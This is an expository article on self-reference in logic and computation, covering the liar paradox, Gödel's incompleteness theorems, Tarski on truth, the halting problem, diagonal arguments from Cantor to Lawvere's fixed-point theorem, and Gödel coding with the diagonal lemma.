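# Self-reference in logic, computation and language: Gödel's theorems, the halting problem and the liar paradox

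## The three arguments and the basic notions

Self-reference occurs when a sentence, a formula or a program is about itself, or operates on itself or on its own description. The sentence "This sentence is in English" is about itself, a formula of arithmetic can be about the number that encodes it, and a program can take its own text as input. Most examples are of no consequence, but a few have shaped modern logic. They include the liar paradox, which Greek philosophers already knew in the fourth century BC, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, on what a formal system of mathematics cannot prove. Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. A related result in computer science is the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Logicians treat these cases together because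 the same short argument recurs in them, in which one applies something to its own description and then reverses the result.

### The liar, Gödel's sentence and the halting argument

The liar paradox starts from a sentence that says of itself that it is not true. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". We reach a contradiction whether we suppose that L is true or that it is not. If L is true, then what it says holds, so L is not true. If L is not true, then, since this is what L says, L is true.

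Gödel's sentence is like the liar sentence, but with provability in place of truth. Suppose that some axioms for arithmetic prove only truths. Gödel found a way to write a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove G". If the axioms proved G, then G would be false, which contradicts the assumption. So the axioms do not prove G, and G is therefore true. They do not prove the negation of G either, since the negation is false.

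The halting problem argument constructs a program that does the opposite of what another program predicts it will do. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the argument in its usual modern form. Suppose a program D could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether that program would halt on that input or run for ever. A programmer could then use D to write another program, q. Given the text of a program p, q runs D to check whether p would halt on its own text. If p would halt, q enters an endless loop; if p would not, q halts at once. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. So q cannot exist, and since q would be easy to write if D existed, D cannot exist either.

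Written out, the three conclusions look alike:

- L is true if and only if L is not true.
- G is true if and only if the axioms do not prove G.
- q halts on its own text if and only if q does not halt on its own text.

The line about L is a contradiction, and L is a sentence anyone can write down. The line about q is also a contradiction, but q exists only if D does, so the sensible response is to conclude that D does not exist. The line about G is not a contradiction unless one insists that truth and provability are the same thing, because a sentence can be true and unprovable.

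### What the liar argument assumes

The informal argument moved freely between L and the claim that L is true. These moves rely on the T-schema, the principle that, for every sentence φ, "φ" is true if and only if φ. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, counted a definition of truth as adequate only if every such equivalence follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the schema into two rules, "capture", which leads from φ to "φ is true", and "release", which leads back. With these rules, the derivation takes four steps.

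1. Either L is true or L is not true (the law of excluded middle).
2. Suppose L is true. By release we have L itself, which is the statement that L is not true. So L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose L is not true. That statement is L, so by capture L is true. Again L is both true and not true.
4. Both cases yield the same contradiction, so it follows with no supposition left standing.

In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence whatever, so anyone who accepts the four steps must also accept that 1 = 0.

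The argument depends on three assumptions: L is meaningful, the T-schema holds for L, and classical logic applies. Each of these is disputed.

L uses ordinary words and correct grammar, although most people's first reaction is to call it meaningless. A liar sentence need not even look odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard, without noticing that the room is 101. If the writer had been next door, the same words would have made an ordinary claim about the blackboard in room 101. If the words are meaningless when written in room 101, then meaning depends on facts that a competent speaker may not know.

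A more systematic version of the same reaction denies that "true" ever describes sentences, and treats "it is true that all cats are black" as just a longer way to say that all cats are black. L is then meaningless because every sentence of its form is. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski objected that this also rules out legitimate uses of "true". A historian might conjecture that all the theorems of some ancient mathematician are true, including those in undiscovered works. The historian could not state this conjecture without using "true" to describe sentences, because nobody can list the theorems.

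Another common reply, that L is neither true nor false, does not resolve the paradox for L. It does block the derivation for "This sentence is false", which requires every sentence to be one or the other. But a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, and that is what L says of itself. Giving up excluded middle is not enough either. Suppose L is true. By release, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition, so L is not true. But that is what L says, so by capture L is true. This derivation does not use step 1. Keeping the full T-schema therefore requires a deeper change to logic than dropping that one law.

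Tarski divided the assumptions differently. He called a language "semantically closed" if it has names for its own sentences, contains the word "true" as applied to them, and allows its speakers to assert all instances of the T-schema. A semantically closed language in which the ordinary laws of logic hold is inconsistent, so we must give up either semantic closure or some of those laws. Tarski saw no need even to discuss the consequences of changing logic, and gave up semantically closed languages for scientific purposes. This doesn't resolve the paradox in English, because English speakers do call English sentences true. The paradox still has no generally accepted solution.

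### Paradoxes, limiting theorems and harmless sentences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) defines a paradox as reasoning that seems sound, starts from assumptions that seem true, and ends in a contradiction. The liar argument fits this definition. The halting argument also reaches a contradiction by equally sound reasoning, but it is not a paradox because it starts from an assumption that there was never much reason to believe. The contradiction refutes that assumption and so proves the limiting theorem that no program does what D was supposed to do.

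The difference lies in how firmly people hold the assumption that must be given up. If a village barber, himself a villager, shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves, then he shaves himself if and only if he does not. Hardly anyone finds this troubling, since no such village exists. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, points out that Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves can be answered the same way, by denying that the set exists. People find that harder to accept because they took it for granted that every description picks out a set.

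Yanofsky goes further and holds that there are really no paradoxes, only limitations. This is right about the barber and D, but too hasty about the liar. The limitation would have to be that a language cannot talk about the truth of its own sentences, and Yanofsky grants in passing that natural languages do. The liar remains a paradox until somebody gives a reason to reject a particular assumption of the argument; it is not enough to observe that one of them must be wrong. Tarski called the appearance of such a contradiction "a symptom of disease". He also applied the liar argument to a formal language of arithmetic. Nobody had assumed that such a language could define truth for its own sentences, so there the argument proves that it cannot.

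Self-reference often leads to neither a contradiction nor a limit. "This sentence contains five words" is true, and replacing "five" with "four" makes it false. Counting the words settles this, and the count does not depend on whether the sentence is true. "This sentence is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller, is stranger. We can assume that it is true or that it is not true without contradiction, but nothing determines which assumption is correct. So self-reference is not enough to produce a contradiction, even when combined with the word "true"; the liar sentence also needs the word "not".

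### Theories and proofs

Gödel's argument depends on an exact notion of proof. For most of the history of mathematics, as Tarski recounts, a proof was whatever argument convinced people. Starting with the German logician Gottlob Frege, logicians replaced this with the formal proof, a finite list of sentences in which every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a fixed rule. One such rule allows the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". The rules depend only on the shapes of the sentences, so a machine can check a proof.

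A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language together with everything provable from them; the usual letter is T. Gödel's theorems concern theories whose axioms a program can recognise. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose language can express statements about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … using addition and multiplication. A handful of its axioms fix how these operations behave. The rest express the principle of induction, with one axiom for each formula φ(x):

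*If φ(0) holds, and φ(x + 1) holds whenever φ(x) does, then φ(x) holds for every x.*

PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is always consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "some number has 0 as its successor" is consistent, because the axiom is true of the hours on a twenty-four-hour clock, where 0 comes after 23. The theory is unsound because the axiom is false of the natural numbers. The informal argument about G assumed soundness. Consistency is a weaker assumption, and it can be stated without mentioning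 truth.

A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Gödel's sentence G shows that the theory in question is incomplete. This does not mean that some truths are beyond all proof, because "provable" always means provable in some particular theory. Adding G to the axioms gives a different theory, in which G has a one-line proof.

### Programs and decidable questions

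A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out, with no limit on time or memory. The English mathematician Alan Turing made this precise in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He began with a person calculating with pencil and paper, and reduced that activity to a machine with finitely many internal states. The machine scans one square of a paper tape at a time and, depending on its state and the symbol on that square, writes or erases a symbol, shifts the tape by a square and changes state. Gödel and the American logician Alonzo Church proposed definitions that look quite different from Turing's, but all the definitions pick out the same functions. The choice of programming language therefore makes no difference to what programs can do in principle.

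Turing also gave each machine a number that encodes its instructions. For instance, the machine that prints 010101… for ever has a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. Because a number can be written on a tape, a machine can work on the description of another machine or on its own. Turing designed a universal machine that imitates any machine whose description it receives.

A computable function is one that some program calculates. It is total if the program halts with an answer on every input, and partial if the program may run forever on some inputs. For example, a program could take a number n and search the numbers in order for the n-th pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there are infinitely many such pairs, the function is total. If there are only finitely many, the program searches forever once n exceeds the number of pairs, but its text gives no obvious sign of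 this.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one program answers it correctly for every input. For example, "Is n prime?" is decidable. It matters that the same program must handle every input, because for any single program and input, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" correctly answers "Does it halt?" The halting argument shows that no one program answers this question correctly for all programs and inputs.

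Some questions are only semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every "yes" but may never return a "no". One example is whether PA proves a given sentence. A program can generate all the proofs of PA one after another and stop when it reaches a proof of the sentence, but if there is no proof, it runs forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gap between confirming every "yes" and deciding the question is, at a very abstract level, the essence of Gödel's first theorem.

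Logicians also call a single sentence "undecidable" when a given theory neither proves nor refutes it. G is undecidable in this sense, even though a program that just prints "G is true" gives the correct answer.

### Chronology

Tradition credits the liar paradox to Eubulides of Miletus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, he included it in a list of seven puzzles, as a question about a man who says that he is lying. Very little is known of his life, but Seuren (2005) puts his birth at perhaps 405 BC and says he took over a small school of philosophy at Megara, near Athens, in 380 BC. Medieval logicians wrote at length about such sentences, and the mathematical history begins in the nineteenth century.

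- **4th century BC:** Eubulides poses the liar.
- **1891:** Georg Cantor uses a diagonal argument to show that the natural numbers have more subsets than members.
- **1901:** Russell finds the contradiction in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.
- **1931:** Gödel publishes the incompleteness theorems.
- **1935:** Tarski's treatise on truth in formalised languages appears in German, two years after the Polish original.
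- **1936:** Turing proves that there are questions about machines that no machine can decide.
- **1969:** The American mathematician F. William Lawvere derives results of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski from one general theorem.
- **1975:** The American philosopher Saul Kripke shows how a language can contain its own truth predicate.

The entry for 1936 does not mention halting, and neither does Turing's paper. Turing designed his machines to print digits forever, and he proved it undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits and whether it ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar halting argument to a 1952 textbook by the American logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the halting problem undecidable. If a machine counts as having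 halted when it prints a certain symbol, his theorem about printing becomes the theorem about halting.

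## The diagonal argument in its general form

A small table is enough to show how the argument works. Take three functions, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and write out their values as rows:

| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal is 010. Flipping each digit gives 101. This function cannot be one of the rows, because it differs from row 0 at input 0, row 1 at input 1 and row 2 at input 2.

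Here we could have known by counting that a function was missing, since there are eight such functions and only three rows. The diagonal argument doesn't rely on counting, so it also works for infinite tables. Adding the missing function as a new row leaves a larger table that fails in the same way. Higuchi (2026) explains in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that each new row has its own diagonal entry, and the flipped diagonal differs from the row there.

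### The theorem and its proof

Let A be a set of inputs, B a set of values, and E a function that takes two members of A, a and x, and returns a member of B, E(a,x). Row a is the function that sends x to E(a,x). Each member of A is therefore both the label of a row and an input to every row, so a row can be applied to its own label.

*Theorem. If every function from A to B is a row of E, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, that is, a value b with g(b) = b.*

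The proof takes three steps.

1. Given g, define a new function h by h(x) = g(E(x,x)). This is the diagonal with g applied to each entry.
2. Since h is a function from A to B, it is a row. So there is a label a such that E(a,x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Put x = a. Then E(a,a) = h(a) = g(E(a,a)), so E(a,a) is a fixed point of g.

Limits follow from the contrapositive. If some g has no fixed point, then some function from A to B is not a row, and the proof identifies one, h. When B is {0, 1}, the flip, which swaps 0 and 1, has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s has its own flipped diagonal as a row.

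The proof uses less than the theorem assumes. Yanofsky remarks that step 2 needs a row only for functions built the way h is. A table may therefore lack nearly every function from A to B and still provide a fixed point for a particular g, as long as it contains the row for the h built from that g. Constructions that use the theorem to obtain fixed points, such as sentences about their own codes, depend on this.

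### Cantor, Russell, Grelling and Richard

Four well-known arguments fit the scheme as follows.

| | Entry E(a,x) | Flip | Missing row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | 1 if x belongs to the subset labelled a, otherwise 0 | swap 0 and 1 | the set of all x that do not belong to the subset labelled x |
| Russell | 1 if the set x is a member of the set a, otherwise 0 | swap 0 and 1 | the sets that are not members of themselves |
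| Grelling | 1 if the adjective a is true of the word x, otherwise 0 | swap 0 and 1 | the words that are not true of themselves |
| Richard | the x-th decimal digit of the number that phrase a defines | 0 becomes 1, any other digit becomes 0 | the number whose digits are the flipped diagonal |

Cantor's theorem is that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose someone proposes a list of all sets of natural numbers that begins with the even numbers (labelled 0), the primes (labelled 1) and the empty set (labelled 2). We can construct a set that is missing from the list by including each number exactly when it is not in the set it labels. The new set leaves out 0, which is even, and contains 1, which is not prime, and 2, which is not in the empty set. It differs from each set on the list on at least one number, that set's label. The same construction works for any set A and any attempt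 to label all its subsets with its members, so some subset is always left without a label. Since A also has at least one subset for each member x, namely {x}, it has strictly more subsets than members.

The argument works even when the rows do not form a list. In a passage by Cantor that Yanofsky reprints in translation, the labels are the real numbers from 0 to 1, which cannot be listed, and the rows are functions from those numbers to {0, 1}. Cantor wrote the supposed labelling as a function φ(x,z) of two variables and considered a function g(x) that differs from φ(x,x) for every x. His argument is the general one for a particular choice of A and B.

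Russell found his paradox by applying Cantor's proof to a supposed set of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* reconstructs the reasoning. A set of everything would contain all its subsets as members, so each subset could be its own label and none should lack one. But Cantor's construction still produces a subset without a label. When every set labels itself, that subset is the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves.

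As with the village barber, the argument proves only that there is no such set, and it uses no facts about sets. It is a theorem of pure logic that, for any relation F, there is no y such that every x bears F to y if and only if x does not bear F to itself. The contradiction comes from also assuming that every condition determines a set, a principle called unrestricted comprehension. Frege's system for arithmetic implied this principle, as he realised when Russell wrote to him in June 1902. The second volume of Frege's main work was already in press.

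Set theorists responded by restricting which collections are sets. In 1908 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo replaced unrestricted comprehension with an axiom of separation, under which a condition can only pick out members of a set that already exists. For any set B, there is then a set R_B of those members of B that are not members of themselves. If R_B belonged to B, it would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so R_B does not belong to B. The reasoning that produced a contradiction in Frege's system now proves that no set contains everything. Because separation only produces subsets of existing sets, Zermelo also needed several further axioms to specify which sets exist.

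Other set theories block the paradox at different steps. John von Neumann's 1925 theory lets the collection R exist as a "proper class", which has members but cannot be a member of anything. In terms of the table, R is a collection of inputs that has no label. W. V. Quine's 1937 theory keeps a set of everything but uses a system of levels to restrict the conditions that can define sets, which excludes "x is not a member of x".

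The diagonal argument does not favour any of these theories over the others, since R is not a set in any of them. It also does not show that any of them is consistent. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré complained in 1909 that Zermelo had built a wall against troublemakers from outside without asking whether there were any inside. This was a fair point, because blocking the known derivation of a contradiction does not rule out others.

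Grelling's paradox concerns "heterological" adjectives, which are those that are not true of themselves. "Monosyllabic" is heterological because it has five syllables, while "polysyllabic" is not. "Heterological" is therefore heterological if and only if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this derivation alongside that of Russell's paradox, and the two match line by line once we replace each adjective with the set of things it is true of.

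But Russell's solution is harder to accept here. We can deny that R exists, but we can hardly deny that the word "heterological" exists, or that someone has just defined it. We can, however, question whether the table has a definite 0 or 1 in every place. Higuchi points out that ordinary language has no mathematical function that determines, for every adjective and every word, whether the adjective describes the word. But leaving the troublesome entry blank fails for the same reason as calling the liar sentence neither true nor false. If "heterological" is not true of itself, for whatever reason, then it is heterological.

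### Richard's paradox and the missing table

The French mathematician Jules Richard published his paradox in a letter to a scientific journal, *The principles of mathematics and the problem of sets* (1905). List all combinations of letters, shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and keep the ones that define real numbers. For example, "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, divided by ten" defines 0.314159… If this is the fifteenth phrase on the list, its diagonal entry is the fifteenth digit, which is 9 and flips to 0. The flipped diagonal gives a number that differs from every number on the list. Yet the instructions for finding it are themselves a phrase that defines a real number, so it should be on the list after all. (The choice of flip needs some care. Yanofsky replaces each digit d by 9 − d, which could produce 0.4999…, and this is the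 same number as 0.5000…, which may be on the list.)

Yanofsky applies the general scheme to Richard's paradox, then admits that the paradox "remains" and that he cannot explain why. Richard himself argued that the phrase that causes the paradox has no meaning where it occurs in the list, because it refers to the whole list. Poincaré adopted a variant of this solution. Simmons (1994), in *A paradox of definability*, argues that neither solution works as stated.

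For formal languages, the problem is clearer and lies in the table itself. Richard's phrase uses the notion "the number that the n-th phrase defines". By an argument like Tarski's about truth, a formal language cannot in general express this notion for all its own phrases. The paradoxical phrase therefore belongs to a richer language, which has a longer list of phrases.

*Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz, 2011) shows that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which every real number is definable in the language of set theory. Mathematicians sometimes argue that some real numbers must be undefinable because the definitions can be listed and the real numbers cannot, but this argument fails for definability in that language. Cantor's theorem still holds in these models, so no list in the model contains all its real numbers.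 The definitions do not provide such a list because the model lacks the function that takes each definition to the number it defines, and therefore lacks Richard's table. This does not settle Richard's paradox for English, which has the word "defines" and lets its speakers apply it to English phrases.

### Why the functions must be restricted

So far the theorem has only shown that something is missing. It looks useless as a source of fixed points, because its hypothesis almost never holds for ordinary sets and functions. Suppose that B has two different elements, b₀ and b₁, and let g send b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀. Then g has no fixed point, so some function from A to B is not a row. Higuchi concludes that every function from A to B can be a row only when A is nonempty and B has exactly one element. The only function from B to B then sends that element to itself, so the fixed point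 is trivial.

Useful fixed points therefore require a smaller class of functions. The proof still works if we permit only certain functions, provided that h is permitted and every permitted function from A to B is a row. This restriction may exclude the function g that swaps b₀ and b₁.

In Higuchi's example, A and B are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers. The permitted functions are those we can describe by a set of instructions, which may be infinite. Each instruction has the form "output n once the input contains all of these numbers" and mentions only finitely many numbers. We can number these instructions. In Higuchi's numbering, 14 stands for "always output 4", and 98 for "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". A set of numbers is then also a set of instructions, so we can let E(a,x) be the result of applying the instructions in a to the input x. If a is {14,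 98}, the empty set yields {4} and the set {1, 2} yields {4, 7}.

Every permitted function is a row of this table, since the numbers of its instructions form a set. So every permitted function has a fixed point. For instance, the only fixed point of the function that adds 1 to each member of a set and then puts in 0 is the set of all natural numbers. The function that replaces a set by its complement, the numbers not in it, has no fixed point, but it is not permitted. Adding a number to its input removes a number from its output, and no instruction of the allowed form can remove an output. The example thus avoids the flip even though B has more than one element. Computable functions avoid it in a different way, because a program may run for ever without giving an answer that could be flipped.

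### Lawvere's version

Lawvere's theorem of 1969 covers all such restrictions at once. It belongs to category theory, where a category consists of objects, maps between them, and a rule for composing the maps. The objects might be sets, with all functions between them as maps, or spaces, with only the continuous functions. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (reprinted 2006), Lawvere carried out the three-step proof with "function" replaced throughout by "map of the category", so only the maps of the chosen category have to be rows.

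Lawvere stated the theorem for cartesian closed categories, where one can form pairs of objects and the maps from A to B themselves form an object. He added that the theorem requires only the ability to form pairs. Russell's paradox illustrates this, because its table is the membership relation between sets and the argument never has to collect all the functions on sets into an object.

Lawvere also weakened the requirement that every map be a row of the table. A "point" of an object is a map into it from a one-element object; for ordinary sets, points are elements. The table is *weakly point-surjective* if, for every map h from A to B, there is a point a of A such that E(a,x) = h(x) at every point x of A. In some categories, row a and h can still be different maps, because different maps can agree at every point.

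One of Higuchi's examples shows how this can happen. The objects are sets with a mirror symmetry, and the maps are functions that respect the symmetry. One object has three elements, a centre, a left and a right, and the mirror exchanges left and right. Only the centre counts as a point, because the mirror moves the other two. One map sends all three elements to 0, and another sends the centre to 0 and the two sides to 1. These maps are different, but they agree at the object's only point. Weak point-surjectivity therefore cannot distinguish them, but the proof still works because it evaluates row a only at the point a.

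Some other weaker versions of the condition are not enough. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in an online reference work on category theory, gives a counterexample using infinite sequences of points on a circle. A list of such sequences can come as close as we like to every sequence. The values of a continuous function on this list determine all its other values, so category theorists regard the list as covering the whole space in one sense (it is an "epimorphism"). But if g rotates the circle by a quarter turn, it moves every point and so has no fixed point. The proof fails here because it needs a row that matches h exactly at the row's own label, and the list only guarantees rows that come close to h.

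In a commentary on the reprint, Lawvere wrote that he had wanted to "demystify" the theorems of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from some very simple algebra. The algebra is simple, but the derivation also requires a proof that arithmetic satisfies the hypotheses of Lawvere's theorem. A later section discusses whether that theorem explains why all these cases resemble one another.

### Leaving the diagonal, and weaker axioms

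Yanofsky restated Lawvere's theorem in terms of sets and functions, and worried that leaving out categories might lose something. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, shows that it loses very little. Lawvere's hypothesis and conclusion concern only the values of maps at points, so we can replace each object by the set of its points and treat maps that agree at every point as the same. This gives a category of sets with extra structure and functions that preserve it, which is the setting Yanofsky intended for his version.

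Yanofsky also generalised the argument so that it need not follow the diagonal. To make a function that differs from every row, we only have to flip one entry in each column, with at least one flipped entry in every row. In the table at the start of this section, we could use column 0 to differ from row 1, column 1 to differ from row 2, and column 2 to differ from row 0. Those entries are 1, 0 and 1, and flipping them gives 010, which is also missing from the table. The table may even have more columns than rows. Yanofsky uses this version to recast a theorem in complexity theory, with words as columns and machines as rows. Each word's column is used to differ from the row of the machine whose number is the word's length.

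Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference plays a role if the argument also works with entries off the diagonal. For Cantor's theorem, the answer depends on how we label the table. When each row has exactly one column assigned to it, we can rename the columns so that the chosen entries lie on the diagonal, and the theorem is the same under either labelling. In Grelling's paradox the labels are not arbitrary, because the column for "heterological" is about the same word that labels the row, so the diagonal does represent a word's application to itself.

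Roberts finds that the proof doesn't need most of Lawvere's setting. The proof requires copying an input, turning x into the pair (x,x), but not discarding half of a pair. For example, consider functions between countably infinite sets that take each value only finitely many times. Discarding the second half of a pair is not such a function, because infinitely many pairs have the same first half, so pairs lack a property that Lawvere's theorem requires. The diagonal argument still works, because if F(a,x) is a permitted function whose values are natural numbers, then F(x,x) + 1 is also permitted and differs from every row of F. Roberts's fixed-point theorem also assumes a row only for the single function h, not for every map.

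### What an application still has to prove

The more general the theorem becomes, the less it establishes about any particular case, which is the main theme of Higuchi's survey. Anyone who applies the theorem must specify the permitted maps, show that h is one of them, find a single label a that works for every input x rather than a separate one for each, and define "equal". In arithmetic, the fixed point is a sentence that is provably equivalent to a statement about its own code, though the two may be different strings of symbols. For programs, it consists of two programs that behave alike, though their texts may differ.

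A proof can fail if it treats equivalent formulas as identical. To turn a theory into a category, Lawvere treated provably equivalent formulas as one map. But equivalent formulas have different codes. For example, φ and "φ and φ" are equivalent, but "x is the code of φ" is true of only one of their codes. An operation that turns a sentence into a statement about its code can therefore give inequivalent results for equivalent sentences. Lawvere allowed for this with a relation between codes and sentences that lets one class of equivalent sentences have many codes. Yanofsky's derivation of the diagonal lemma applies such an operation to whole classes of equivalent sentences, so it has a gap as it stands. Higuchi avoids the problem by working with the codes of individual formulas.

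*Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) instead builds codes into the abstract setting. It derives Cantor's theorem, the diagonal lemma and a fixed-point theorem for programs from one general result, which it describes as a partial extension of Lawvere's theorem to settings where the way something is written matters. Each application still requires showing that codes with the required properties exist. For arithmetic, this means showing that a theory such as PA can express the operation of putting a formula's own code into that formula.

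## How a formula can refer to itself

The formulas of arithmetic are about numbers, and their language has no word for "this sentence". But a sentence can refer to itself without such a word, as W. V. Quine showed with an English example:

> "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields falsehood when appended to ...

The sentence describes the operation of writing a phrase in quotation marks and then writing it again without them. Applying this operation to "is a short phrase" gives the true sentence "'is a short phrase' is a short phrase". Applying it to the phrase quoted in Quine's sentence gives Quine's sentence itself. The sentence therefore states that it is false, which makes it a version of the liar paradox.

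No sentence can contain a complete quotation of itself, because a sentence is always longer than anything it quotes. Quine's sentence quotes only half of itself and describes how to build the whole from that half. The same method works for other properties. If we replace "a falsehood" with "eighteen words" in both places, the sentence correctly states its own length.

Kauffman (2011), in *Categorical Pairs and the Indicative Shift*, discusses an even smaller example by the logician Raymond Smullyan. A machine prints strings of symbols, some of which have meanings. For any string X, RX means that the machine can print XX, and ~RX means that it cannot. If X is ~R, then ~RX is ~R~R, which means that the machine cannot print ~R~R. If the machine prints only truths, it can never print this string, so the string is true. The symbol R works like the phrase "appended to its own quotation", because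 RX is a statement about X written twice.

### Coding formulas as numbers

To do the same in arithmetic, we need numbers that stand for formulas. One simple coding gives each symbol a two-digit number:

| 0 | S | + | × | = | ¬ | ∧ | ∀ | ( | ) | x | ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

S means "the successor of", so SS0 names 2. The numeral for n is 0 with n copies of S in front. Adding the mark ′ to x gives further variables, x′, x″ and so on. We can define other symbols, such as ∃ for "there is", from those in the table.

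The formula x = S0 consists of the symbols 20, 14, 11 and 10, so its code is 20,141,110. We can recover the formula by splitting the code into pairs of digits. Replacing x with the numeral for 2 gives SS0 = S0, the false sentence that 2 is 1, with code 111,110,141,110. Gödel instead used the symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes. For instance, if 0, S, = and x have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, then x = S0 has the code 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 = 75,600. Either coding works for what follows.

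Under such a coding, operations on text become operations on numbers. The code of "x =" is 2014 and the code of "S0" is 1110, so the code of "x = S0" is 2014 × 100² + 1110, or 20141110. In general, appending a string of k symbols means multiplying by 100ᵏ and adding the string's code. A program can replace a variable in a formula or check a proof, so it can also do the matching calculation on codes.

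The language of PA has addition and multiplication but no notation for powers such as 100ᵏ. Gödel solved this by encoding a finite sequence in two numbers, a and b. The entries of the sequence are the remainders when we divide a by 1 + b, 1 + 2b, 1 + 3b and so on. For example, if a is 1562 and b is 6, the divisors are 7, 13 and 19, and the remainders are 1, 2 and 4. Every finite sequence has such a pair. We can therefore express "y is the k-th power of 2" in PA as "there are numbers a and b whose sequence starts with 1, doubles k times and ends with y".

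The same trick works for every computable function, because a formula can express that some sequence records all the steps of a calculation and ends with the value y. If the function has the value m at n, PA also proves that m is its only value there.

### The diagonal lemma

We can now define an arithmetical counterpart of appending a phrase to its own quotation. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by replacing the variable in the formula with code n with the numeral for n. For the formula x = S0, n is 20,141,110. Replacing x with the numeral for n gives a false sentence with 20,141,110 copies of S to the left of the equals sign. The code of that sentence, d(20,141,110), has 40,282,228 digits, but d is still simple to define, and a short program could calculate it.

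*Diagonal lemma. For every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).*

Here T is PA or any theory that extends it. Inside formulas, b and ⌜ψ⌝ stand for the numerals for those numbers. Suppose first that the language has a symbol for d, with axioms that let T calculate its values. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Let β(x) be the formula φ(d(x)), and let b be its code.
2. Let ψ be the sentence β(b), which is φ(d(b)).
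3. By definition, d(b) is the code of the formula with code b after the numeral for b replaces its variable. The formula with code b is β(x), so the result of the replacement is β(b), which is ψ. Therefore d(b) = ⌜ψ⌝.
4. This equation is the result of a calculation, so T proves it. Since ψ is φ(d(b)), T also proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

In Quine's sentence, the unquoted phrase corresponds to β, its quotation to the numeral for b, and the whole sentence to ψ. The proof also fits the table of the general diagonal argument. The entry in row n and column m is the sentence we get by putting the numeral for m into the formula with code n, and d(n) is the code of the diagonal entry in row n. The function g turns a sentence σ into φ(⌜σ⌝). The argument needs only the row for β, and ψ is the diagonal entry in that row.

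The usual language of PA has no symbol for d, but it has a formula D(x,y) that expresses "y = d(x)". Higuchi therefore takes β(x) to be ∃y(D(x,y) ∧ φ(y)), "some number is d(x) and has the property φ". With b as the code of this new β, the sentence β(b) again has the code d(b). T proves that d(b) is the only y for which D(b,y) holds, so the equivalence follows as before. Picollo, in *Reference in Arithmetic*, gives a version with "every" in place of "some", and notes that a much weaker theory than PA, with no induction axioms, is enough.

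Gödel's 1931 paper contains only the instance in which φ is "not provable". Picollo credits the general lemma to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose book on logical syntax appeared in 1934. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, instead credits a 1939 paper by the American logician J. Barkley Rosser. He also found that many basic textbooks still omitted the lemma half a century after Gödel's paper.

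### What a sentence says of itself

Gödel described his sentence as stating its own unprovability. The lemma yields only an equivalence, and logicians disagree about whether this justifies the description. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) argues that it does, because to work out what a sentence says we have to interpret it, always within some theory. On this view, ψ says of itself that it has the property φ if the theory proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

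Picollo calls this the naive view and argues that it makes self-reference trivial. Any provable sentence, such as 0 = 0, is equivalent to the statement that its own code equals itself, since the theory proves both. A sentence ψ that is not provable is equivalent, by logic alone, to "the code of ψ equals itself, and ψ". So every sentence would refer to itself. Picollo grants that this does not make every sentence say of itself that it is provable, because few sentences are equivalent to that claim. But 0 = 0 is one of them, and it is not about provability in any ordinary sense.

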